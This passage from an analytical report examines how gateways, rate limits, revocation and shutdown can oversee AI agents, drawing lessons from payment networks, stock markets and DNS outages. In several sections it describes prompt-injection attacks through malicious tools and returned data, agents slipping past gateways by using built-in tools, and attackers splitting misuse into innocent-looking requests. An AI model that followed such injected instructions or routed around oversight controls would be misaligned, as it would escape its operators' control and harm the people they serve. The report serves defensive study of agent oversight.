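Rate limits are harder to set than they look, because an agent can start other agents. One common kind of limit is the token bucket. For example, the gateway might give each agent a bucket that holds up to 60 tokens and refills at one per second. (These tokens are just a count, not login tokens.) Each call uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the call has to wait. An agent that has been idle can therefore make 60 calls at once, but only one per second after that. In t seconds it can make at most 60 + t calls, which is 120 in the first minute and 3,660 in the first hour.

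Kodathala's gateway uses a counter that resets at fixed intervals, which is simpler than a token bucket. With a limit of 60 calls per minute, an agent could make 60 calls in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next. A token bucket would allow 62 calls in those two seconds instead of 120.

Suppose an agent starts 200 sub-agents to compare fares, and each gets its own full bucket. Together they can make 200 × 60 = 12,000 calls at once, and then 200 per second. Every agent has kept to its limit, but their combined calls may overload the airline's website. If the agent and its sub-agents share one bucket, they can make 60 calls at once and then one per second, however many sub-agents there are.

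The shared bucket also slows down honest work. If each of the 200 sub-agents makes one call, 60 calls go through immediately and the last of the other 140 waits two minutes and 20 seconds. An operator could reasonably allow a larger bucket for harmless searches and keep a small one for payments.

To make agents share a bucket, the gateway has to know which ones belong together. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An orchestration platform records the agents it starts, but not those that an agent starts elsewhere. A simpler solution is to count every call against something the whole family shares, such as the principal's account. Kodathala's counters work this way, with one count per tool for a whole workspace. This works well unless someone opens many accounts, since each account is counted separately.

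The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm. Errico and colleagues point out that one request can trigger a chain of actions in several services, and that deleting a database takes only one token. Limiting the money spent or records read would often be more useful than limiting calls.

### Stopping an agent

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall. A gateway might block an agent's payments for ten minutes once they reach £5,000 in an hour, then let a small one through as a test. This works without anyone watching, but the breaker trips only after the agent has spent the first £5,000, and it will never trip for an agent that wastes £4,000 an hour.

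Credential revocation lasts longer. If an identity broker withdraws the agent's access to the airline, later calls fail even if they don't pass through the gateway. Revocation works immediately if the airline's system checks every call with the broker. If the system instead accepts any token with a valid signature until the token expires, an agent with a one-hour token may keep its access for up to an hour. Revocation can't recover data the agent has already copied, and it doesn't affect a second credential that the operator doesn't know about.

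An orchestration platform can shut an agent down, which ends its planning as well as its calls. Sub-agents on other systems may keep running, and stopping a task halfway can cause new problems, such as a paid flight with no hotel or a half-updated database. Chan and colleagues also warned that users may find it hard to stop an agent if stopping it would cause failures elsewhere or put them behind competitors.

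Even a perfect shutdown does not undo actions an agent has already taken. An email stays sent, and the bank or the airline has to cooperate for a refund to go through. The operator can at least use the log to find which actions need reversing.

### What one model provider caught

The most detailed public evidence that an intermediary can stop misuse across many accounts comes from a model provider. Model providers do a different job from tool gateways, but they also receive traffic from large numbers of unrelated agents and can ban any account.

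Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

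The group had used Anthropic's coding agent for tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, with thousands of requests at the peak and several operations per second. A filter that judged each request separately could easily have missed this, so the case supports monitoring accounts over time more than improving filters.

Anthropic doesn't say when the operation started, so we can't tell how long detection took. The ten days cover only the investigation. The group had enough time to break into a handful of its targets, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. Banning the accounts couldn't end that access. Anthropic also notes that it could see only the use of its own models, which leaves out anything the group did with other software or by hand.

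Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it gives a better idea of what a provider misses. In one, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio used Anthropic's model for the conversations and other companies' models for images and for the replies it suggested to its human workers. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with no visible sign of the deception. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other providers what it had found.

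Other cases show how hard it can be to tell who is behind an account. Criminals used one stolen access key for about three weeks, and their requests would have appeared under the name of the company they stole it from. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity.

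These are a company's own accounts of its successes, so readers can't tell from them how much it missed. Enforcement is still substantial. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only those with enough detail to study. Some detection also depends on outsiders, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

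### Results with and without a gateway

No published study seems to have measured whether operators detect or stop harmful agents faster with a gateway than without one. A good test would run the same incidents in both conditions and record the time from the first harmful call to the alarm, the time until the agent stopped and the number of false alarms. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, matches each attack with defences that might help, but says the matches don't measure how well the defences work.

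There is some evidence that a gateway can block attacks. When Kodathala put the gateway in front of the 15 models, none of the eight attacks succeeded. Without it, up to five had succeeded on the models that completed the test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the system's owner and the attacker wasn't the owner, so the gateway was bound to refuse. As Kodathala acknowledges, the useful finding is that the outcome no longer depended on the model.

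A second test used simulated banking tasks and two models. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients, and it blocked all seven harmful calls the models made. But no attack fully succeeded, with or without the gateway. The rule also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% for both models. Both results are weak evidence, because each condition had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, and one person did both the design and the testing.

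*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of seven widely used gateways in their default settings. Four of them show the agent every available tool at once, and three make it search for the tools it needs. The attacks hid malicious instructions in tools or in the data that tools returned. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time on average when the gateway showed every tool and 30.9% when the agent had to search. Success on ordinary tasks was almost the same for both designs. The best gateway still let through 21.3% of attacks.

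Nearly all of the difference came from malicious tools, which an agent is less likely to encounter if it has to search for tools. Instructions hidden in returned data worked about equally well with both designs. Low attack rates can also be misleading. With the older GPT-5.1, one gateway had an attack rate of only 11.3%, but this was because the agent behind it failed at most tasks, including the attacker's. It completed just 23.3% of its ordinary tasks.

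The main results show that the choice of gateway matters a great deal, and that many attacks still work when a gateway runs with its default settings. They can't show how much protection a gateway adds, because they don't include agents without one.

### What stays out of reach

A gateway has no effect on agents that don't use it. Someone can run a downloaded model on their own computer and connect it directly to tools, without a commercial intermediary. A company's own agents can also bypass its gateway by accident. Kodathala tested two agent systems that had a gateway but also kept their own built-in tools for files, commands and the web. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. A company can prevent this by turning those tools off, blocking every network route except the one through the gateway, and keeping access keys away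 from the agent, but only for agents it controls.

Even when traffic does pass through them, intermediaries each see only part of what an agent is doing, as in the flight example. Logins also make it harder for a gateway operator to scan many tools in advance, as Sohail found. If someone divides a task among several gateways, each operator sees even less of it.

A permitted call can also serve a harmful plan. An agent may have permission to read the customer list and to email suppliers, and a policy that checks one call at a time will let it email the list to a supplier. Kodathala says this design and others like it share this limit. A gateway could record that the agent has read private data and then restrict where it can send messages. That would stop the leak, but it would also block many harmless emails sent after the agent reads the list. No permission rule will help when the principal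 has the harmful plan and is authorized to use the tools.

Stricter filters stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work. Anthropic faced this trade-off in biology when researchers used its models to redesign toxins, work that could lead to new medicines or new poisons. Its filter mostly allowed the work because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The company concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent in such technical fields, and that the safest way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users. The provider then judges customers rather than individual requests, which gives it a lot of say over who may do the research.

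Defenders of intermediaries can accept these limits and still argue that partial coverage is worth having. Most people use an agent with its default settings and have no reason to bypass its gateway. An agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to evade controls either. One stuck in a loop will hit its rate limit, and one that misreads "delete the old bookings" will hit a rule against mass deletion.

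Kodathala's work draws on 11 cases from an exercise in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents and looking for failures. Kodathala counts seven failures of identity or permission and two cases of runaway resource use, so a gateway could in principle have addressed nine of the 11. But because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases aren't a fair sample of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

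The reply is stronger for accidents than for deliberate attacks. The share of harmful actions that gateways prevent is roughly the share that reaches them times the fraction of those they stop. If gateways stop half of the harmful actions that reach them, and 90% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks go through a gateway, they prevent 45% of accidents and 10% of attacks. Nobody has good figures for either the share that reaches gateways or the fraction they stop. The fraction of all agents that use gateways is a poor substitute for the first figure, because attackers can choose to avoid them.

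Attackers sometimes go elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Anthropic model and a competitor's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Yet the espionage group of 2025 used a commercial model despite the monitoring, presumably because the model was good enough to be worth the risk. As long as the most capable models and the most useful tools are available only through intermediaries, some serious attackers will use those intermediaries too.

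## What have payment networks and stock markets learned from control at intermediaries?

Finance has the longest record of oversight through intermediaries. Card networks pass payments between banks that may have no other relationship, and most investors can reach a stock exchange only through a broker. Card networks and brokers can both refuse a transaction before it happens. Regulators publish fraud figures and investigate failures, so there is much better evidence about these intermediaries than about AI gateways.

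### A card payment, step by step

Suppose the travel agent from the flight example pays for its £640 ticket with a company card. The airline's website sends the card details and the amount to the airline's bank, called the acquirer. The acquirer sends an authorisation request to the card network, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the company its card. The issuer approves or declines the request, and its answer returns by the same route, usually within a few seconds. The money moves later, when the network works out what each bank owes the others.

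Any of these four parties can stop the payment, and each has different information. The airline can reject a booking from a device it associates with earlier fraud. The acquirer knows how many of the airline's customers have disputed payments. The network can compare the payment with traffic from thousands of banks and attach a risk score. The issuer knows the customer's credit limit and spending habits. According to a Forrester study of Mastercard's fraud product, Mastercard supplies the risk signals and each issuer sets the rules for responding to them. One bank might decline every high-scoring payment, while another texts the customer first.

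That seems a good model for agents, because the party with the widest view advises and the party that knows the customer decides. It also limits the damage from a bad score, unless most issuers follow it automatically.

Chargebacks give merchants and acquirers a reason to be careful. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the issuer can take the money back from the acquirer, which normally takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest this with evidence such as a delivery record, and the network's rules determine who wins. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the acquirer usually bears the loss, so it has good reason to check merchants before accepting them. Networks can also fine or exclude merchants with too many disputes.

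European law gives payment firms another incentive to keep fraud down. Unless an exemption applies, they must use strong customer authentication, which means checking two independent things, such as a phone and a fingerprint. A firm that uses an exemption becomes liable for unauthorised payments, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB). One exemption lets firms with low fraud rates skip the check on remote payments of up to €500 that they judge to be low-risk, so they can offer customers a faster checkout.

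### Who pays for fraud?

In 2024, fraud took 0.033% of the value of payments on cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), or €3.30 in every €10,000. Fraud on debit and prepaid cards from large US banks more than doubled, from about $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The US rate is higher, but the two figures cover different cards, so comparing them directly would be unfair.

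The Federal Reserve also publishes how merchants, issuers and cardholders divided the losses. Multiplying those shares by the fraud rate gives each group's loss per $10,000 of payments:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Issuers | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | $0.14 | $3.84 |
| **Total** | **$7.80** | **$17.63** |

Fraud more than doubled, but issuers' losses hardly changed relative to spending. Issuers therefore had little extra reason to refuse payments, although they have the most power to do so because they make the final decision on each one. This doesn't prove that issuers became careless. Their spending on fraud prevention rose over the same period, and much of the shift in losses to merchants came from online shopping, where merchants bear about 65% of fraud losses. Still, an AI gateway may have too little reason to police agents well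 if its customers bear the losses from its mistakes.

Extra checks seem to reduce card fraud. In the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the merchant's bank was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, fraud rates were about 17 times those for domestic payments. Some of that gap must come from other differences between the payments. Such comparisons can be misleading. For example, bank transfers with strong authentication had more fraud than those without. The EBA and ECB explain that firms exempt many low-risk transfers from strong authentication, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

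Criminals also adapt to controls. When chips made cards harder to copy, US fraud moved from shops to remote payments. Johan Gerber, Mastercard's head of security solutions, told Fortune that criminals now seem to be moving from cards to transfers between bank accounts, where they trick people into sending the money themselves.

In this kind of fraud, the login is real and the customer has approved the payment, but someone has manipulated the customer. It is the closest parallel to a web page misleading an agent. In the EEA, such manipulation made up more than half of transfer fraud by value in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of all losses from transfer fraud, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud.

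In the UK, banks have to reimburse many of these victims. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that 88% of eligible losses were reimbursed in the scheme's first year. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, complains that 66% of these scams start online and another 17% through telecoms, in industries that don't have to pay. It has an obvious interest in sharing the bill, but the complaint is fair. If an agent pays a thief because of instructions hidden in a tool, the registry that listed the tool was probably better placed than the bank to catch them.

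The same trade body says that UK banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That implies criminals stole about £720 million. The 70p figure probably overstates the benefit, because five tries with the same stolen card may count as five attempts.

### What the wider view adds

None of these figures isolates the network's contribution, because merchants, banks and networks all screen the same payments. The nearest thing to a measurement is the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, an experiment with the Bank of England on bank payments rather than cards. (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is an organisation owned by central banks.)

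The project simulated a year of payments in a country like the UK, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. It added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, involving about 1% of the accounts. Detection models then flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. In one condition, each bank had fairly detailed information, but only about its own customers. In another, the payment system's operator could see payments across all the banks but had much less information about each account.

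The banks found 44% of the illicit accounts and the operator found 39%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they caught 12% more accounts than they had alone, which implies they found about 49% of the illicit accounts. The gain was 26% for types of scheme that the models had not seen before. For some complex schemes across several banks, the operator's analysis doubled accuracy.

The wider view helped, but it could not replace knowing the customer. About half of the flagged accounts would still have belonged to innocent people, since the models flagged roughly as many accounts as there were illicit ones. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to an investigation, but not if it freezes the account.

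The data were artificial, and experts designed the laundering schemes, so real criminals might be easier or harder to catch. Models that learned from confirmed cases did far better than models that only looked for unusual behaviour, but they needed the banks to keep reporting which alerts had been right. This finding seems likely to hold for real laundering too. An operator without these reports would lose much of the benefit of its position.

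### Checks before every order

Stock markets had to decide whether customers trading at high speed could skip the intermediary's checks. Some US brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without screening them first. Traders called this "naked" access. It saved a little time on each order, but an error in a client's software could send faulty orders to the market and leave the broker to cover the losses.

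The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to any broker with direct access to an exchange, including one that lends its access to clients. The broker must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes, according to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*. The broker itself must control these checks, with a narrow exception for clients that are also registered brokers. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

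Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, was subject to the rule when its own software ran out of control on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the failure.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

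In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending child orders for purchases and sales it had already completed.

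Knight had received 212 customer orders that triggered the fault, and in about 45 minutes the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

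Staff had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. While trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

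Most of the checks that Knight lacked have a plausible equivalent at an agent gateway:

| What Knight lacked | A similar check for agents |
|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Compare an agent's total payments with what its principal requested |
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocks further orders | One spending limit for an agent and all its sub-agents, which blocks payments automatically |
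| A second person to review new code on each server | A second review before a change reaches every customer's agents |
| Tests of old code that remained callable | Removal of old tools and permissions |
| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | A named person with authority to shut the gateway down |

The position of the checks also mattered. Knight checked orders before they reached its router, and those orders were fine. The fault was in the router itself, the last system before the exchange, where almost no checks were in place to catch it. An agent gateway that approves a request and then passes it to its own retry or scheduling software could have the same weakness.

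Knight's case also shows that a rule achieves little if firms treat it as paperwork. Its compliance department had listed the existing controls and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on test data by mistake, and it had fixed that system without looking for similar gaps elsewhere. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm had lost in the disaster.

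### Halting a whole market

Broker checks stop one firm's orders, but US exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. They pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the October 1987 crash, and 7% falls triggered four of them in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

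A trading halt gives traders time to check the news, find cash and correct errors. A working group that included the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the March 2020 halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. This finding is encouraging, but nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts, and the exchanges were partly judging their own rule.

The main worry is that a halt can cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If traders expect trading to halt once the market has fallen 7%, they have a reason to sell at 5% or 6% while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modeled it mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and found that a halt rule makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

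China's experience in January 2016 fits the model. Its new rule paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market after 7%. The thresholds were so close that when trading resumed after the pause, sellers rushed to get out before prices hit the 7% limit. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended it. Share prices were already falling for other reasons, so the rule wasn't the only cause of the closures.

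Agents might behave similarly. If a shared gateway slows everyone down when traffic passes a known level, developers have a reason to make their agents send requests early, which would bring the slowdown forward. The Chinese case also suggests setting the level that triggers a full shutdown well above the level that triggers a pause. US halts cover all the exchanges at once, because traders would otherwise move to whichever one was still open. Competing gateways would likewise have to agree to act together to halt a dangerous pattern of agent activity.

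### Visa Europe, 1 June 2018

Visa's European network had two data centres in the UK, each able to handle all the network's payments if the other failed. Each centre had a main switch and a backup switch to direct traffic between computers. On Friday 1 June 2018 this arrangement failed for about ten hours.

Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals 'rare' datacentre switch fault as root cause* quotes Visa's letter to the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee about its European outage. A component in the main switch at the primary data centre failed only partly, so the backup switch didn't take over. The faulty centre then kept trying to synchronise messages with the healthy one. American Banker's *Visa blames European outage on systems it had been phasing out* reports that these messages formed a backlog, which slowed processing at both centres.

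Visa's staff received the alert at 2.35 pm but did not completely switch off the faulty system until about 7.10 pm. Service was back to normal at 12.45 am. About 35% of payments failed during two periods, one of ten minutes and one of 50, and about 7% failed during the rest of the outage. In total, 5.2 million of the 51.2 million attempted payments failed. Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage* adds that 2.4 million of these were in the UK, where the failures affected 1.7 million cards.

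A complete failure would probably have done less harm, because the backup switch would have taken over. Knight and Visa each had a faulty component that kept running and no quick way to isolate it from the healthy ones. Visa told the committee that it was developing a more automated way to do so.

The outage did less harm than it could have because many shoppers had cash or another card, and some payments went through on a second attempt. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator warned that a longer outage could have disrupted other payment systems too. Although the Bank of England (2019) had not found that Visa broke any rule, it used its legal powers to make Visa carry out every recommendation of an independent review, with the accounting firm PwC checking Visa's progress.

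The case for card networks still holds despite the outage, because ten hours is a small part of years of service. Agents may have fewer alternatives than shoppers, though. A shopper whose card fails can pay in cash, but an agent whose only credentials are inside a gateway can't do anything until the gateway recovers.

### Payment rules for agents

Card fraud systems look for behaviour that is unusual for a person, such as 20 purchases in a minute, but this may be normal for an agent. Merchants also have reason to block automated visitors, because many of them are testing stolen cards. In 2025 card networks and technology companies published several schemes to deal with these problems.

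Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps a merchant distinguish an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. The agent signs its web request with a secret key, and the merchant checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signature covers the time and the merchant's site, so a thief who copies the request can't use it later or on another site. The check identifies the agent but doesn't show whether its principal wants the purchase.

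Mastercard's Agent Pay, from the flight example, gives the agent its own substitute card number. The issuer can set separate limits for the agent. If the agent misbehaves, the issuer can cancel that number and the employee's card will still work.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving what the principal wanted. The principal signs digital statements, called mandates, that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. If the traveller is present, they sign a mandate for the exact ticket and price. If not, they sign one in advance with conditions, such as an economy seat to New York next week for no more than £700. Another mandate shows the network and the issuer that an agent took part.

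OpenAI and the payments company Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a chat assistant. The merchant receives a token instead of the card number, and the token works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. A thief who steals a £640 token for an airline can't use it to buy a laptop elsewhere. The merchant remains the seller, so it can refuse the order, and it handles refunds and disputes.

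These limits would stop many of the failures that a simple access key allows. They work less well if someone tricks the agent into a purchase that the limits allow. Suppose a fake travel site persuades the agent to buy a worthless ticket for £690. The purchase would meet the conditions of the advance mandate, and the token would be valid because the agent requested it for that merchant. The traveller might notice the unfamiliar name, but only if they looked at the final purchase.

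Bank customers in Europe can use strong authentication once to add a payee to a trusted list, then skip it on later transfers to that payee. European data show a higher fraud rate for these transfers than for bank transfers in general, which is another reason for caution about advance approval. A list of approved recipients is still useful, but an agent's operator shouldn't assume that every payment to someone on the list is safe.

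It is harder to say who bears the loss from the £690 ticket. A signed mandate is evidence, but what it proves depends on the law and the network's rules. The bank could argue that the traveller authorised the purchase by signing the mandate, and the traveller could reply that they never agreed to buy from a fraudster. The nearest precedent is subscriptions, where the customer authenticates once, when signing up, and the merchant takes later payments without a new check. But a subscriber has chosen the merchant, while someone who signs an advance mandate may not have. If courts treat a misled agent's payment as authorised, customers could bear most of the losses, as they already do for bank transfers.

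Early use is probably modest, since the firms Reid and colleagues interviewed mostly kept their agents in-house or in narrow customer-facing roles. The Federal Reserve's fraud figures end in 2023 and those of the EBA and ECB in 2024, before any of the four schemes existed, so they can't show whether signed mandates and limited tokens reduce fraud.

### What most tool calls lack

Every card payment has the same basic fields, including an amount, a currency, a merchant and a card, so a network can compare a £640 payment to an airline with millions of similar ones. A tool call, by contrast, can have whatever arguments the tool's developer chose. A call that sets a record's status to "closed" might close a support ticket or somebody's bank account, so a gateway can't assess the call without information about what the tool does.

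The amount of a payment or trade also gives a rough measure of the possible harm. Banks can set a spending limit without understanding the purchase, and Knight Capital could have caught its fault by comparing the number of shares ordered with the number traded. There is no similar total to check when an agent summarises confidential files and emails them to a client.

Finance also has a steady supply of confirmed fraud cases, because cardholders read their statements and dispute payments they don't recognise. Fraud models are trained on the results. Few people read their agent's tool-call logs, so if an agent sends a customer list to the wrong company, perhaps nobody will report it, and the gateway's operator will have one less example to learn from.

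Card networks also have a responsible party for each participant. Every merchant has an acquirer that accepted it and may have to pay for its fraud. The publisher of an MCP server may have proved only that it owns a domain name, and no bank is responsible for it. Disclosing a file to a stranger also can't be reversed the way a payment can be through a chargeback.

The lessons from finance therefore apply best to tool calls that resemble payments, such as refunds, bookings and orders for computing power. Developers could extend them to other risky calls by having each call state a quantity, such as the number of records it would delete or people it would message. A gateway could then limit these totals much as it limits spending. Where possible, the gateway would have to count the records or recipients itself, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also get the number wrong.

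## Why do so many services fail when one provider fails?

Visa's 2018 outage disrupted card payments, but shops' websites and their customers' phones kept working. When an internet infrastructure firm fails, however, seemingly unrelated services often stop together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause is often a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone stops everything that depends on it. The firms tend to publish accounts of these outages afterwards. The accounts are self-reported, but they are detailed enough to trace how a small fault became a large outage.

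### The attack on Dyn

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other. When someone opens a website, their computer requests the address from a resolver, usually a server run by their internet provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it requests it from the site's authoritative name server, which holds the official record. The resolver then keeps a copy for a set time, which can be a few seconds or a day. An agent's call to a remote tool normally starts with the same lookup.

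Many sites pay another firm to run their authoritative name servers. If those servers stop answering, resolvers can still direct visitors to a site until their saved copies of its address expire. After that, visitors can't find the site, even though its own computers are working.

On 21 October 2016, attackers flooded the name servers of one such firm, Dyn, with junk traffic. Dyn (2016) traced much of it to Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. The first attack lasted from about 11:10 to 13:20 UTC and the second from 15:50 to 17:00, and some effects continued until 20:30. Kephart reports in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure* that at the peak about 75% of a monitoring firm's test locations got no answer from Dyn.

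Some of the flood came from legitimate resolvers, which tried again when they got no answer. Traffic at many addresses rose to 10 to 20 times its normal volume. The retries made the attack look much bigger than it was, and Dyn later estimated that the attackers had used no more than 100,000 devices. Dyn also had trouble filtering the traffic, because the retries looked much like the attackers' requests.

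When Dyn failed, some companies that weren't its customers also lost service. Pinterest used Fastly, a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of websites close to their visitors. Fastly used Dyn, so Pinterest went down too (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020, *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*). In a talk on the same research, Kashaf and colleagues put the number of affected domains at 178,000.

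### Did websites add a second provider?

A site can protect itself from this kind of failure by using two DNS providers, or one provider and its own servers. The attack on Dyn publicly showed the risk of relying on a single provider. In *Evidence of Decreasing Internet Entropy*, Bates, Bowers and colleagues call this precaution comparatively cheap and "puzzlingly rare".

Kashaf and colleagues compared the same popular websites in 2016 and 2020. They call a site critically dependent on a provider if the site loses a service whenever that provider fails. The table gives the share of sites that changed their DNS arrangements.

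| Change from 2016 to 2020 | Top 100 sites | Top 100,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from own servers to one outside provider | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Moved from one outside provider to own servers | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Dropped a backup | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Added a backup | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| **Net change in critical dependency** | **−2.0 points** | **+4.7 points** |

All but the very largest sites became more exposed to provider outages, while those few became slightly safer. By 2020, 85% of the top 100,000 sites were critically dependent on an outside DNS provider, compared with 28% of the top 100. Kashaf and colleagues suggest that smaller sites can't afford their own servers, and that setting up two providers is harder than it sounds.

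Dyn's own customers seem to have reacted. In 2020, 17% of the top 100 sites still used Dyn, more than any other provider, but only 2% relied on it alone. Twitter, for example, had added its own name servers.

Meanwhile, the share of the top 100,000 sites that were critically dependent on one of the three largest DNS providers rose from 29.3% in 2016 to 40% in 2020. Part of the reason was that sites wanted protection against attacks like the one on Dyn. Cloudflare filtered out such attacks by routing all of a site's DNS traffic through its network, so the site couldn't have a second DNS provider as a backup.

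Indirect dependencies increase the number of sites that one provider's failure can affect. Kashaf and colleagues found that the DNS provider DNSMadeEasy was critical to about 1% of sites directly, but to 25% when they included sites that depended on it through DigiCert, a certificate authority. Certificate authorities verify websites' identities, and a browser may check with one that a site's certificate is still valid. Probably fewer than 25% of sites would break if DNSMadeEasy failed, because many browsers load the page even if they can't complete that check.

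Later measurements don't suggest that sites have spread their risk. *Measuring the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (2021) found that over 75% of popular sites used a single organisation for their name servers. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) compared popular sites in 150 countries in May 2023 and May 2025. Overall concentration in hosting hardly changed, though Cloudflare's share rose by 3.8 percentage points on average. *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience* (Phokeer, 2025) reports a sharper rise in concentration among CDNs for the 10,000 most visited sites, from a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.245 in June 2021 to 0.341. These results are compatible because Habib and colleagues count all hosting, while Phokeer counts only CDNs.

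### One empty record at Amazon

Attackers caused Dyn's outage, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours in October 2025 without being attacked. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of one program that interfered with each other.

Many AWS customers and many of AWS's own services use a database called DynamoDB. Its traffic goes to a large and changing set of machines, so AWS updates its DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

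Late on 19 October, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then began to apply it. During unusual delays in that process, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest one everywhere. The first Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was now out of date. The second Enactor had started deleting old plans, and it deleted the one that the first had just applied. This emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB's main address in the region.

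The automatic system could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. This kind of fault is called a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. It could not have happened with a single Enactor, but AWS ran extra copies, which protected it against a different kind of failure.

AWS divides the effects into three periods, which overlap (times are Pacific, on 19 and 20 October):

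| Period | What failed | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | New connections to DynamoDB | Empty DNS record |
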